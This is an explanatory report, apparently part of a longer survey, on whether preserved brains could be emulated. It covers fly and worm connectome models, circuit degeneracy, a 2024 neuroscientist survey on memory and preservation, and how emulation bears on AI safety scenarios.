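Researchers can study hormones and learning rules in other flies and add them to a model, but they can't get one fly's memories that way. Shiu and colleagues tested their predictions on flies other than the one whose brain was mapped, which worked because feeding and grooming circuits are much the same in every fly. Lappalainen and colleagues combined separate partial wiring maps and repeated the same pattern across the visual field, which would remove most differences between individuals. Such tests can show that a model has captured what flies have in common, but not that it has kept anything one fly learned.

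A model built from synapse counts would probably leave out some of a fly's memories. It gives every synapse the same strength, but flies learn about smells partly by weakening synapses. In Asis's simulation, the two lessons together weakened the plastic connections by only 2.8 percent on average, mostly in cells that responded to the two odours. If a real fly learned the same lessons and its synapses became weaker without becoming fewer, a model built from a map of its brain would start with those connections at full strength, and the simulated fly would approach the smells the real fly had learned to avoid.

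The memory might still be in the preserved tissue, in the size of the synapses or the number of receptors, but this kind of model uses neither. Lappalainen and colleagues' training method doesn't recover the memory, because it gives all synapses between the same two cell types the same strength.

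## What a wiring diagram leaves undetermined

Modellers can predict a good deal about how a fly feeds and grooms from a wiring diagram, a few constants shared across neurons, and a rule for which connections excite and which inhibit. The roundworm *C. elegans* has been harder to model. It has only 302 neurons and researchers have had its wiring since 1986, but nobody has built a faithful emulation of it.

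### Forty years with the worm's wiring

White and colleagues pieced together the 1986 map from five worms. For a long time biologists had little other data to go with it. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, they first switched on worm neurons with light in 2005, and following individual neurons in a live worm is still hard because its brain bends as the worm moves.

OpenWorm is a volunteer project that began in 2011. It models the worm from its ion channels up to its muscles, and the simulated worm can crawl. But researchers have electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers borrow values from other species. In the version the survey describes, signals pass from the nervous system to the body but not back.

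BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, includes that feedback. It has 136 of the worm's neurons and 14 types of ion channel, and it zigzags towards a chemical much as a real worm does. Its developers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity matched recordings from living worms, so the match isn't an independent test of the wiring.

Recordings of brain activity without a wiring diagram haven't solved the problem either. One group trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. The survey estimates that predicting two minutes would take about 30 times as much data.

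### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) directly measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They genetically modified worms so that a pulse of light would activate a neuron and a glow would show when any neuron became active. They held 113 worms still under a microscope and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all pairs in the head.

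Only 6 percent of the pairs showed a reliable response under the team's strict statistical test. Neurons joined by a direct synapse were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart, so the wiring did matter. But many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

The team also built a model from the connectome, using gene expression to estimate which connections excite and which inhibit. When they stimulated the same neurons in the model, its predictions of how strongly other neurons would respond were worse than guessing the average response every time. Optimizing the strength and sign of each existing connection improved the fit, but it was still poor.

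Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides into the surrounding fluid, where they reach any nearby cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has few, weak outgoing synapses, but when the team stimulated it, three types of neuron responded strongly even though the model predicted they would stay silent. In mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally, those responses shrank or disappeared. The team found 53 other pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, often within a second or so.

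Neuropeptides can also reverse a synapse's expected effect. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but in practice it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide.

The modified worms crawled at a fifth of the normal speed or less, so their signals may not be normal either. Wrong assumptions in the model could explain part of the mismatch, but not the silent synapses or RID's effects, which the team measured without the model. Diffusing peptides probably matter more in a worm a millimetre long than in a mammal, where they have much farther to travel.

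### Fitting the wiring to the recordings

The same laboratory later got a much better match. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that has connections only where the worm has synapses. The team fitted the strengths of these connections to the stimulation experiments. In worms left out of the fitting, the model predicted the neurons' responses 92 percent as well as the responses' reproducibility would allow. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that the worm lacks did not improve the match.

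The wiring diagram contained most of what the model needed, except the weight of each connection, which the team could get only by recording from living worms.

The implications for neuropeptides are less clear. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, told The Transmitter (*Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*) that wireless signals might be very important for particular connections even if they are a small part of the total. The model might also have hidden these signals, because it explains responses between unconnected neurons as signals passing through several others. With enough adjustable strengths, it could account for a peptide signal like RID's that way. It would then predict the right response through the wrong mechanism, so it would simulate that pathway without emulating it.

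*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* is a draft map of which neurons could signal to which others through peptides. OpenWorm's *DD006* (2026), a design proposal, counts 31,479 such interactions, compared with about 5,000 chemical synapses, and says only 5 percent of the peptide interactions overlap with the synaptic wiring. It proposes simulating the worm with and without peptides, then testing whether the two simulations differ in the same way as normal worms and the mutants. When OpenWorm published the proposal in February 2026, its simulations didn't yet include peptides.

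### One behaviour from many settings

Very different values for the numbers missing from a wiring diagram often produce the same behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. Modellers therefore can't identify an animal's actual values just by searching for a set that reproduces its behaviour.

The standard demonstration is Prinz, Bucher and Marder's *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), which simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs. All the versions had the same wiring but different synapse strengths and mixtures of ion channels. Roughly 450,000 produced a rhythm like a real lobster's, and some of these had very different settings from each other.

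Conversely, one wiring diagram can produce several behaviours. In crabs, neuromodulators (chemicals that change how neurons respond to their inputs) alter this circuit's rhythm without rewiring it.

A circuit of two neurons shows both effects. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, and B inhibits A, through synapses of equal strength. Each neuron also gets an input *I* from outside. A neuron's firing rate is its total input multiplied by its gain *g*, a number for how readily it fires:

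A = g_A × (I_A − B)

B = g_B × (I_B + A)

The table shows the steady firing rates of the neurons in three invented brains with identical wiring. Stimulus 1 gives A an input of 12 and B no input. Stimulus 2 gives A the same input and B an input of 4.

| Brain | Gain of A | Gain of B | A, stimulus 1 | B, stimulus 1 | A, stimulus 2 | B, stimulus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.67 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
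| Y | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Z | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 10.5 |

Someone who recorded only neuron A during stimulus 1 couldn't tell the three brains apart, even though B fires three times as fast in Z as in X. Recording A during stimulus 2 as well distinguishes them. The two readings give two equations with two unknown gains, so one can solve for the gains and then calculate B's response to any stimulus without recording from B.

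A wiring diagram and recordings of neuron A can reveal how fast neuron B is firing only if the synapses' strengths are also known. Doubling B's gain and halving the strength of its synapses onto A would leave A's response to every stimulus unchanged, so no recording of A could show how fast B was firing.

### How many neurons someone would have to record

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied when this reasoning works in larger networks. They used a simulated "teacher" network to stand in for a brain. A "student" network had the same wiring but was not given the teacher's gains or other single-neuron settings. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked how well it predicted the others. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from a circuit that controls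 a larva's movements and the other from the circuit that tracks which way an adult is facing.

After training on a small number of neurons, the student network predicted the activity of the rest well above chance, but it failed without the wiring. The number of neurons it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, the number of independent patterns in it), not on the size of the network. The theory can also be used to estimate which neurons are most useful to record.

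A very large brain with fairly simple activity might need only a few recordings, which is encouraging for emulation. But nobody knows how many independent patterns a human brain can produce over a lifetime. A short recording would capture only the patterns that occurred during it, and might contain no trace of a memory the person didn't recall in that time.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) found something similar in a simulated zebrafish. The researchers could recover the brain's mechanisms only when sensory input was driving its activity. A model could predict that activity accurately under familiar conditions and still get the mechanisms wrong. Knowing the wiring helped a good deal because it ruled out many of these incorrect models.

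The student also used the same equations as the teacher, an advantage an emulator wouldn't have because real neurons won't match a modeller's equations exactly. Even among models with the same wiring that do the same task, the circuit that appears responsible for a behaviour can differ. *FlyHack* (2026) found this when it tested trained versions of the fly visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues.

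Well-chosen stimuli help remove the ambiguity, as they did in the two-neuron circuit. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) propose combining the fly's wiring with stimulation experiments to learn how strongly neurons affect each other in a living brain, but such experiments can't be done on a fixed brain.

### What preserved tissue could supply

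If someone could work out the two gains from the ion channels in each cell, they wouldn't need a recording. So it matters which of the missing features a preserved brain still contains.

| Missing from most maps | Why a model needs it | Could preserved tissue supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ion channels | They set how readily each neuron fires | Probably, since the proteins stay close to where they were, but someone would have to label many types |
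| Gap junctions (electrical synapses) | They pass current directly from one cell to another | Yes, with a sharper scan or labels for the proteins that form them |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | They change how whole circuits respond | It could probably show which cells make and detect each one, but not how much was circulating at a given moment in life |
| Glia | They clear away neurotransmitter and affect how neurons signal | It shows their shapes, with some distortion from fixation, but not their activity |
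| Plasticity rules | They determine how synapses change with experience | No. The rules have to come from living brains, though the molecules at a synapse may show which rule applies to it |

Losing the modulators' momentary levels may not matter much. People wake from circulatory arrest without their exact prior chemical state, so a model could probably start in a typical state. But it would need mechanisms for moving between states. The review *Connectomes* notes that current simulations, unlike a living brain, run in a single assumed state.

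Of the properties missing from a wiring diagram, synaptic strength is the one researchers have come closest to reading from structure. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler and colleagues measured how much a spike in one neuron changed the voltage of another, using connected pairs in slices of mouse cortex. They then examined all the likely synapses between the same two cells with an electron microscope. Strength increased linearly with synapse size. A modeller could use this relationship to estimate each synapse's strength from its size, instead of giving every synapse the same strength as Shiu's fly model does.

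That result comes from one type of connection in one area of the mouse cortex, and the relationship between synapse size and strength may differ for other types. It also describes an average, so a large synapse could be weaker than its size suggests if it rarely releases neurotransmitter, and a silent synapse may look ordinary.

There is no similar conversion for gains, which depend on a mixture of many kinds of ion channel. Expansion microscopy has labelled more than 20 proteins in one sample, but even the worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them. Researchers could instead use a few labels to identify a neuron's type, then look up its other properties in an atlas made from other brains.

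Assigning neurons' properties from an atlas of cell types would lose the differences between neurons of the same type, some of which come from learning. For instance, the CA1 neurons that Uytiepo and colleagues tagged during fear training were harder to fire than their neighbours, but the atlas would give both groups the same gain.

### Must each person be recorded while alive?

Neuroscientists disagree about whether an emulation needs recordings from the person it copies. If it does, the brains now in storage probably can't become emulations, and future clients would have to be recorded with far better instruments than hospitals have.

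Andrew McKenzie of Apex Neuroscience thinks such recordings are unnecessary. He argues that long-term memories and personality must be stored in stable physical structures, because they survive cardiac arrest. Researchers still need to learn how structure produces function, but they can learn this from other brains. McKenzie expects them to decode fixed tissue one circuit at a time, until the objection no longer seems plausible. He works in brain preservation, so he has a stake in the answer, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

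Patients' recovery from circulatory arrest supports his argument, since their brains restart without the aid of any recording. Whatever sets the gains must therefore survive in the cold brain, though perhaps not all of it survives fixation.

The usual evidence for the other side is the failure to emulate the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that decades of such failure show that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information. That is a good argument against using only the wiring, but McKenzie's claim is about everything in the tissue. Deng proposes adding the chemical signature of each connection, along with recordings of whole worms as they behave. A preserved brain might supply the chemical signatures, and other animals might supply the recordings.

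Differences between individuals are a more serious problem for McKenzie. Up to 40 or 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Randi and colleagues found that stimulating the same neuron in different worms could produce responses that differed in size and even had opposite signs, although some of this variation also occurred within a single worm.

Averaging gains across other brains doesn't solve this. In the two-neuron example, A responds to stimulus 1 at a rate of 6 in both brain X and brain Z, but a model that used the average of their gains would give 6.9 for both. Rules from other brains can help only if they let us calculate a particular neuron's gain from what is in that neuron.

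They would also have to be accurate. Some circuits tolerate errors well. If both gains in brain Y came out 10 percent too high, A's rate during stimulus 1 would hardly change, because B's inhibition would compensate. But in a circuit that excites itself, small errors can grow. A circuit that feeds 90 percent of its activity back into itself amplifies a steady input tenfold, while one that feeds back 99 percent amplifies it a hundredfold. Overestimating the feedback by a tenth, from 90 to 99 percent, would therefore make the circuit's activity ten times too strong. A few recordings from the living person might be most useful for correcting such errors.

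Randal Koene's suggestion that recordings might be needed to check an emulation is easier to accept. Friends and relatives could judge whether an emulation seemed like the person, but as the lobster circuits show, the right behaviour doesn't prove that its internal workings are right.

### An experiment that could settle it

To decide between the two views, researchers would need to teach different things to a group of animals of one species, stimulate and record as much of each brain as possible, then preserve the brains and scan them with molecular labels. They would use some of the animals to learn rules for predicting a neuron's gain and synaptic strengths from its structure and chemistry. For the rest, a team that hadn't seen the recordings would build a model of each animal from its tissue alone.

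Each of these models would then be compared with an average model of the species and a model fitted to that animal's own recordings. If the model from tissue did nearly as well as the fitted one, and also captured what that animal had learned, recordings would be unnecessary for that species. If it did no better than the average model, either the labels missed something important or individual recordings are needed. Repeating the test with more labels would help to tell which.

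The worm model that scored 92 percent doesn't answer this question, because its developers fitted it to recordings from many worms, using a shared wiring diagram, and judged it by how reproducible the responses were. A model could do well on that measure without capturing any of the differences between individual worms.

Worms would be the cheapest animals to use. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests mapping 100 of them to see how much their wiring varies. It also cites a 2023 proposal to measure how every neuron responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. But a worm's tough skin keeps out many labels, and worms have little individuality to capture. Larval zebrafish would be better test animals. Janelia's map of one fish will come with recordings of that fish's activity, but rules learned from one fish have to be tested on others. At about $100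 per neuron, each additional fish would cost $10 million or more to map.

A smaller version would be possible with existing methods. Researchers could do for gains what Holler and colleagues did for synapses. They would measure how readily individual neurons fire in slices of mouse brain, then fix the slices and label the ion channels. If they could work out a rule that predicts gains from the labels, and it held in other mice, that would be the first direct support for McKenzie's view on the part of the problem that a wiring diagram can't show.

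## How likely neuroscientists think it is

Nobody has run the experiments that would show whether a fixed brain contains enough information to emulate its owner. In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists to estimate the probability that it does.

### Who answered, and who asked

The survey went to two groups. The first, the "engram experts", had published on the physical basis of memory, and the team found most of them by searching a medical database. The second was everyone whose email address appeared with an abstract in the 2022 to 2024 booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

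| | Engram experts | COSYNE neuroscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Working email addresses | 273 | 3,830 |
| Responses | 33 (12.1%) | 279 (7.3%) |
| Finished the survey | 25 | 205 |
| Payment for finishing | $75 | $20 |

More than nine in ten people didn't reply, so the sample could easily be unrepresentative. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for uploading had no special reason to sign up. Another 82 people started the survey but didn't finish. The team found that those who stopped after the opening questions about themselves were similar in age and education to those who finished, but people who found the later questions absurd could still have been more likely to quit.

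All three researchers have ties to brain preservation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclosed in their preprint that McKenzie works for a preservation provider in Oregon and that Kendziorra runs another, Tomorrow Biostasis. The survey was funded by CryoDAO, which funds cryopreservation research and has Kendziorra on its board. Zeleznikow-Johnston advises the Brain Preservation Foundation, according to Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds*, and wrote a book arguing that society should abolish death. The team published its questions and raw answers, so others can check the analysis, but interests like these are more likely to affect how researchers word a question than how they calculate a median.

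### Where respondents think memory is

In the most quoted result, 70.5 percent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength rather than "molecular or subcellular details". The question began with a statement that some neuroscientists hold this view, which may have led a few of them to agree.

Far fewer, 45.6 percent, agreed that it would be possible, even in theory, to read a specific, non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of a brain that included every biomolecule, and 32.1 percent disagreed. So at least a quarter of respondents think memory is stored mainly in synapses but did not agree that a perfect map of those synapses is enough to read a memory.

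These views are compatible if reading a memory requires more information than storing it. When asked what else might be needed to read a memory, 46.5 percent of respondents chose recordings of neural activity and 43 percent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states. A brain that restarts after circulatory arrest needs neither, but an outsider trying to interpret it might.

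Respondents also disagreed about how much detail matters. Most thought a scan could leave out the atomic structure of molecules, but most also thought it would have to identify the types and positions of at least some individual biomolecules, which an ordinary electron microscope scan doesn't do. For those who wanted this molecular detail, a traceable connectome would be good evidence of preservation, but a scan that showed only the connectome would not be enough.

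### The odds they gave

Three questions asked for probabilities. All three concerned what is possible in theory.

| What respondents had to assume | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation succeeded, and the brain stays preserved indefinitely | Enough information remains to decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| A detailed structural map of one animal's brain, with recordings only from other members of its species | Someone could build an emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour | 40% |
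| A complete structural map at whatever scale matters, with recordings from the same animal | The same | 62% |

The questions exclude damage that occurs between death and preservation, so the answers don't apply to a person whose brain reached the fixative hours after death.

Some of the gap between 40 and 62 percent may come from something other than recording the individual, because in the last question respondents were also told to assume a better map, one that captures everything relevant. Even with both advantages, the median respondent still saw a 38 percent chance that nobody could build the emulation. That remaining doubt is presumably about modelling rather than lost information.

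Emulating a brain needs far more information than decoding a few memories, yet the first two medians are almost identical. Respondents may think preservation keeps either nearly everything or nearly nothing, or they may have answered both questions with one general verdict on the whole idea. The two sets of answers were strongly correlated (0.52), which fits either explanation.

### Why the median describes few people

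The answers to the first question had two peaks, one near 10 percent and one near 75 percent, and a statistical test gave evidence of more than one peak. In *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, a 2026 blog post, Zeleznikow-Johnston writes that the "typical respondent" gave a 40 percent probability. Because the answers had two peaks, very few respondents may have given a probability near 40 percent.

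Suppose nine people answer 5, 10, 10, 15, 40, 70, 75, 75 and 80 percent. The median is 40, but only one person gave that answer. If two more sceptics answer 10 percent, the median falls to 15, although nobody has changed their mind.

In the survey, the median estimate was 50 percent among COSYNE neuroscientists and 30 percent among engram experts. Adding the engram experts, at most 33 people, to the larger COSYNE group lowered the median to 41 percent.

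The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but with so few experts the survey could easily have missed a real difference. It would matter if the people who study engrams were more doubtful. Other evidence on this is weak. Respondents' ratings of their own knowledge of memory were almost unrelated to their answers to the decoding question, though those who rated themselves higher were slightly more doubtful about emulation without individual recordings.

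The strongest correlation in the survey (0.76) was between respondents' own estimates and their guesses about what others would say. People on both sides seem to assume that most of their colleagues agree with them.

It isn't clear exactly why respondents disagree. Their answers vary with whether they think a static snapshot could ever be enough, which is close to the dispute over recording each person while alive. But some of the disagreement could come from respondents reading the question differently. The team hasn't yet analysed hundreds of written comments, in which some respondents who agreed with the synaptic view called their own answer "wild speculation".

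### When they expect emulations

Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of a species. The table shows the median for each.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

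The 2125 date for human emulation is imprecise. Respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 to 2150, so "2125" covers anything from about 2110 to 2137. The survey also set a high standard, requiring an emulation's behaviour to be indistinguishable from the original's, so a "minimal brain emulation" could arrive much earlier. Only about one in ten respondents put the chance that anyone would ever emulate a human below 10 percent.

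Some evidence suggests that neuroscientists are poor at this kind of forecast. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) revisited a 2014 book of essays, many by the people who planned the following decade's large neuroscience projects, and concluded that "we are very bad at predicting exponential technology". For example, the survey closed before researchers reported the 84-fold gain in proofreading speed, and a few more gains like that would make the mouse and human dates look late.

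Faster scanning would help less with the worm, because modellers already have its wiring but still don't know enough about what its neurons and synapses do. If the same problem delays work on mammals, the later dates could be too early.

### What preservation practitioners and doctors think

In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked some of the same questions of people who work on preserving humans for possible revival. Of the 46 people invited, 22 replied. Their views on memory were similar to the neuroscientists', and 81 percent agreed with the statement about connectivity and synaptic strength.

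The practitioners were much more optimistic about the outcome. On average they gave a 62 percent chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive at least one person preserved by 2025. This matches the neuroscientists' 62 percent only by coincidence. The neuroscientists' figure assumed recordings from the living animal, while the practitioners were judging real patients, including badly preserved ones. McKenzie and colleagues say that people in the field are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists.

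In October 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, who also ran the neuroscientist survey, surveyed 334 American doctors for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). They recruited the doctors through Sermo, an online platform for health professionals, and paid them $28 or $43 each. Unlike the invitation to neuroscientists, this one named preservation after death as the subject, so doctors with an interest in it could select themselves.

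The doctors imagined an elderly patient whose brain a team had preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest. Scans and biopsies had shown that its structure was intact down to the synapses, including the positions of key molecules. The doctors gave a median estimate of 25.5 percent for the chance that enough memory and personality remained for revival to be possible one day. Asked more generally whether preservation might allow some form of revival, 27.9 percent found the idea plausible and 47 percent found it implausible.

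The scenario assumed that the structure was intact, so the doctors must have had other doubts. They may doubt that structure is enough, or that anyone could ever use it to revive a patient. The question combined the two, so we can't tell from the answers which doubt they had. It also covered any kind of revival, while the neuroscientists judged decoding and emulation, so the gap between 25.5 and 40 percent doesn't show that doctors are more sceptical about the same thing.

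Gizmodo and Kirkey (2026), in *Doctors say there is a 25% chance a frozen brain or body*, both reported a figure of 72 percent for neurosurgeons, but this is probably a mistake. The published paper puts the medians for all specialties between about 20 and 30 percent, and Zeleznikow-Johnston's blog post describes neurosurgeons as only slightly more optimistic than the rest.

The doctors' views on practical matters may be more useful than their probability estimates, because doctors control what happens around a death. About 71 percent would allow a dying patient to receive a blood thinner to improve preservation, and 12 percent would not. For patients who have chosen an assisted death, 44 percent would let preservation begin after the patient loses consciousness but before the heart stops, and 29 percent were opposed. Legalizing this earlier start would remove most of the delay that limits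 Nectome's method.

### Combining the probabilities

Even a reliable answer about ideal preservation would cover only part of what has to go right for a particular person. McKenzie divides the chance of revival into six steps:

1. The procedure, done ideally, keeps the information behind memory and personality.
2. What happens to this person is close enough to the ideal.
3. The brain stays preserved for as long as necessary.
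4. Civilization survives that long.
5. Someone develops the technology for revival.
6. Someone uses it to revive this person.

The survey of neuroscientists mostly covers the first step, though its emulation questions also touch on the fifth. Multiplying the 41 percent for decoding by the 40 percent for emulation would double-count the possibility that the information is gone, because the emulation estimates already allow for it.

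McKenzie points out that multiplying separate estimates for all six steps is also a mistake, because most of the steps depend on the first. If good preservation keeps what matters, evidence of this should accumulate. More money and skilled people would then enter the field, and someone would be more likely to develop revival and offer it.

The two camps in the survey can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose two steps both depend on static structure being enough, and the optimists and sceptics are equally likely to be right about that. If the optimists are right, each step has a 75 percent chance of success, and if the sceptics are right, each has a 10 percent chance.

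| | Optimists right | Sceptics right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step succeeds | 75% | 10% | 42.5% |
| Both steps succeed | 56% | 1% | 29% |

Multiplying the averages gives 42.5% × 42.5%, or about 18 percent, which is too low because success at the first step is evidence that the optimists are right. If the first step works, the chance that they are right rises from 50 to 88 percent, which raises the chance that the second step works from 42.5 to 67 percent.

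The shared premise also raises the chance that both steps fail to 44 percent, compared with 33 percent if they were independent. Someone who accepts McKenzie's argument should therefore think it more likely that the steps succeed together or fail together.

Extending the example to six steps gives 9 percent instead of 0.6 percent, but 9 percent is too high because some of the steps have little to do with the premise. Whether civilization survives doesn't depend on how well aldehydes preserve synapses. The second step, which McKenzie regards as the field's biggest problem, depends on it only indirectly. A growing field might reach more people in time, but that can't help anyone whose brain is already in storage.

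Opinions on the second step are even vaguer. The practitioners estimated how long a cooled brain could go without blood flow before tracing 95 percent of its synapses became impossible, even with future technology. Most of their even-odds estimates fell between three hours and five days. Kirkey quotes the bioethicist Arthur Caplan as calling successful preservation and restoration "next to impossible", but Caplan was also talking about damage from dying and freezing. Someone could agree with him about most real cases and still agree with the optimists about the survey's ideal case.

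### What a poll can add

The poll shows that neuroscientists don't agree on whether whole brain emulation will work. Most of them see memory as physical structure, but they don't agree on how to read it. These answers can correct a false impression of what experts think, but they aren't new evidence about brains, because the respondents know the same published experiments as everyone else.

The figures can also mislead if people apply them to questions the researchers didn't ask. The online post *Neuroscientist survey says P(brain preservation works) is substantial* presents the result as evidence that current methods have a substantial chance of being good enough to "preserve identity". Zeleznikow-Johnston notes that the survey didn't cover whether an emulation would be conscious or the same person.

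One successful experiment would be better evidence about the disputed premise than a larger survey. If someone decoded a learned memory from fixed tissue without knowing the answer beforehand, the sceptics would have to explain a result they had thought unlikely. Repeated failures with good tissue and good labels would count against the optimists, but less strongly, because the method might not be good enough yet.

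Zeleznikow-Johnston predicts that doctors' estimates will be higher in five or ten years, and has invited sceptics to repeat the survey. A rise after an experiment like that will reflect evidence, but a rise without one may only mean that doctors have become more familiar with the idea.

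## What this means for scenarios in which emulations come before other AI

The neuroscientists in the 2024 survey estimated a 50% chance of a human emulation by about 2125. In much of the best-known writing on emulation, emulations arrive far sooner, before any other kind of AI can do most human work. Some AI safety researchers have hoped emulations would come first, because they would rather trust a copied person than a machine that nobody fully understands.

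### Where the idea comes from

In 2008 it was reasonable to think emulations might come before other AI. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers could probably achieve emulation by extending existing technologies, but they did not think this was true of AI. Microscopes and computers were improving at fairly steady rates, while nobody knew what advances AI still needed. In *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, Sandberg (2013) described emulation as a way to copy biological intelligence without necessarily understanding it.

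Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated emulation as one of several routes to machines far more capable than people, and asked whether anyone should try to speed it up. The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) works out what would follow if emulations, or "ems", arrived first and were cheap to copy. In his scenario, employers make vast numbers of copies of a few hundred exceptionally able people, wages fall to roughly the cost of running an em, and the economy doubles every month or so. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human.

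### Why an emulation might be safer

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. An emulation of a decent person would start with that person's goals, so nobody would have to work out how to build human values into a machine.

Bostrom discusses two more possible advantages. People understand the abilities and limits of human minds better than those of a new kind of AI, and a transition to emulations might be slower, giving society time to adjust. But he also points out that other kinds of AI would probably follow, so humanity would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Emulation would help only if it left the world better prepared for the second.

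*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue, discusses a proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, to copy the people who work on alignment and run the copies faster. It compares this with OpenAI's former plan to build an automated alignment researcher, and suggests that a copied human might come with a better guarantee of good intentions than a language model.

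That guarantee depends on how accurate the copy is. Common antidepressants change how people process emotions, and sedatives such as Valium impair the formation of memories, without first rewiring the brain. An emulation with the right wiring but slightly wrong rules for how synapses change might resemble the original on its first day and then drift over the following weeks, which tests lasting a few minutes wouldn't detect.

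Even a perfect copy of a person would be in a situation no human has faced, because it could duplicate itself, think faster than everyone around it and edit its own mind. People have often abused much less power than that, so the copy's human values would not be much of a safeguard unless someone also limited what it could do.

### The objection from partial knowledge

Some people who worry about AI think emulation research does more harm than good. They accept that a complete, accurate emulation would be very useful, but they expect researchers to learn how to reproduce some of the brain's abilities on a computer long before anyone could build a full emulation. These partial reproductions would have some of a human's intelligence without the character of any particular person, and AI developers could build them into other systems.

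Suppose a laboratory emulated a mouse brain, including the way it learns. Someone else could enlarge the emulated cortex a thousandfold and train the model on any tasks they chose. The result might be very capable, but it would be neither a mouse nor a person, and nobody would have any special reason to trust it.

The critics worry most about using machine learning to fill gaps in a model. Some of Lappalainen and colleagues' trained fly models did their task well even though some of their neurons preferred the wrong direction of motion. This is a nuisance in fly research, but in an emulated person it would mean having working parts that the original person never had. Training makes the model more capable without making it more like the original, which undermines the reason for choosing emulation.

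A secret project could in principle keep its partial results to itself, but it would need many specialists over many years, and they would take what they knew to their next jobs. A project could also reveal less by leaving out the learning rules and copying only the brain's fast electrical behaviour, but the emulation couldn't form lasting memories and might stay accurate for only seconds or minutes.

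One of the three main replies to the critics is that different kinds of brain research carry different risks. A connectome shows what a brain has learned, not how the cortex learns, and neuroscientists have already published thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. A whole-brain map would add less to their knowledge of the cortex than to their knowledge of the small, specialized groups of neurons deep in the brain that drive feelings such as loneliness. Those circuits might help explain why people care about each other, which would be useful for alignment but do little to make AI more capable.

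Another reply is that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. The 2026 analysis that separates scanning a brain from "functionalization", or working out the rules its neurons follow, attributes about 3 percent of AI progress to neuroscience. From this it estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. This is reassuring about ordinary research, but it doesn't answer the critics, who are concerned about an emulation project that succeeds. Past neuroscience may have contributed little because it never came close to explaining how the brain learns.

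The last reply is that a leak would hardly matter because AI developers are advancing quickly without any help from brains. That is persuasive as long as they are free to continue, but not if governments halt AI development, because a leak could then help someone get around the halt.

### Who could be copied

Preservation research affects these scenarios mainly by determining whose brain could be emulated. The safety argument requires an emulation of a particular, trusted person, and Hanson's economy requires copies of particular skilled workers, so a species-generic emulation would not work for either. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects the first emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many brains.

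Whether individual emulations can follow depends on the disagreement described earlier, over whether a fixed brain contains enough information by itself.

| | If static structure is enough | If each person also needs recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sources | Anyone with a well-preserved brain, including people who died long before | Only people whose brain activity someone recorded while they were alive |
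| Main obstacles | Scanning and modelling | Scanning, modelling and recording |
| What storage achieves | A person can wait for the technology | A person can wait, but only if they made the recordings first |

In the first case, a person doesn't have to be alive when the technology arrives, so someone who died in 2030 could be the source of an emulation in 2060. But few of the brains already in storage are likely to qualify, because most reached the fixative hours or days after death. The best candidates would be future patients who arranged prompt preservation, mostly through assisted dying. These terminally ill volunteers might not include the people whom a government or laboratory would most like to copy, such as healthy alignment researchers, who would have to die to take part.

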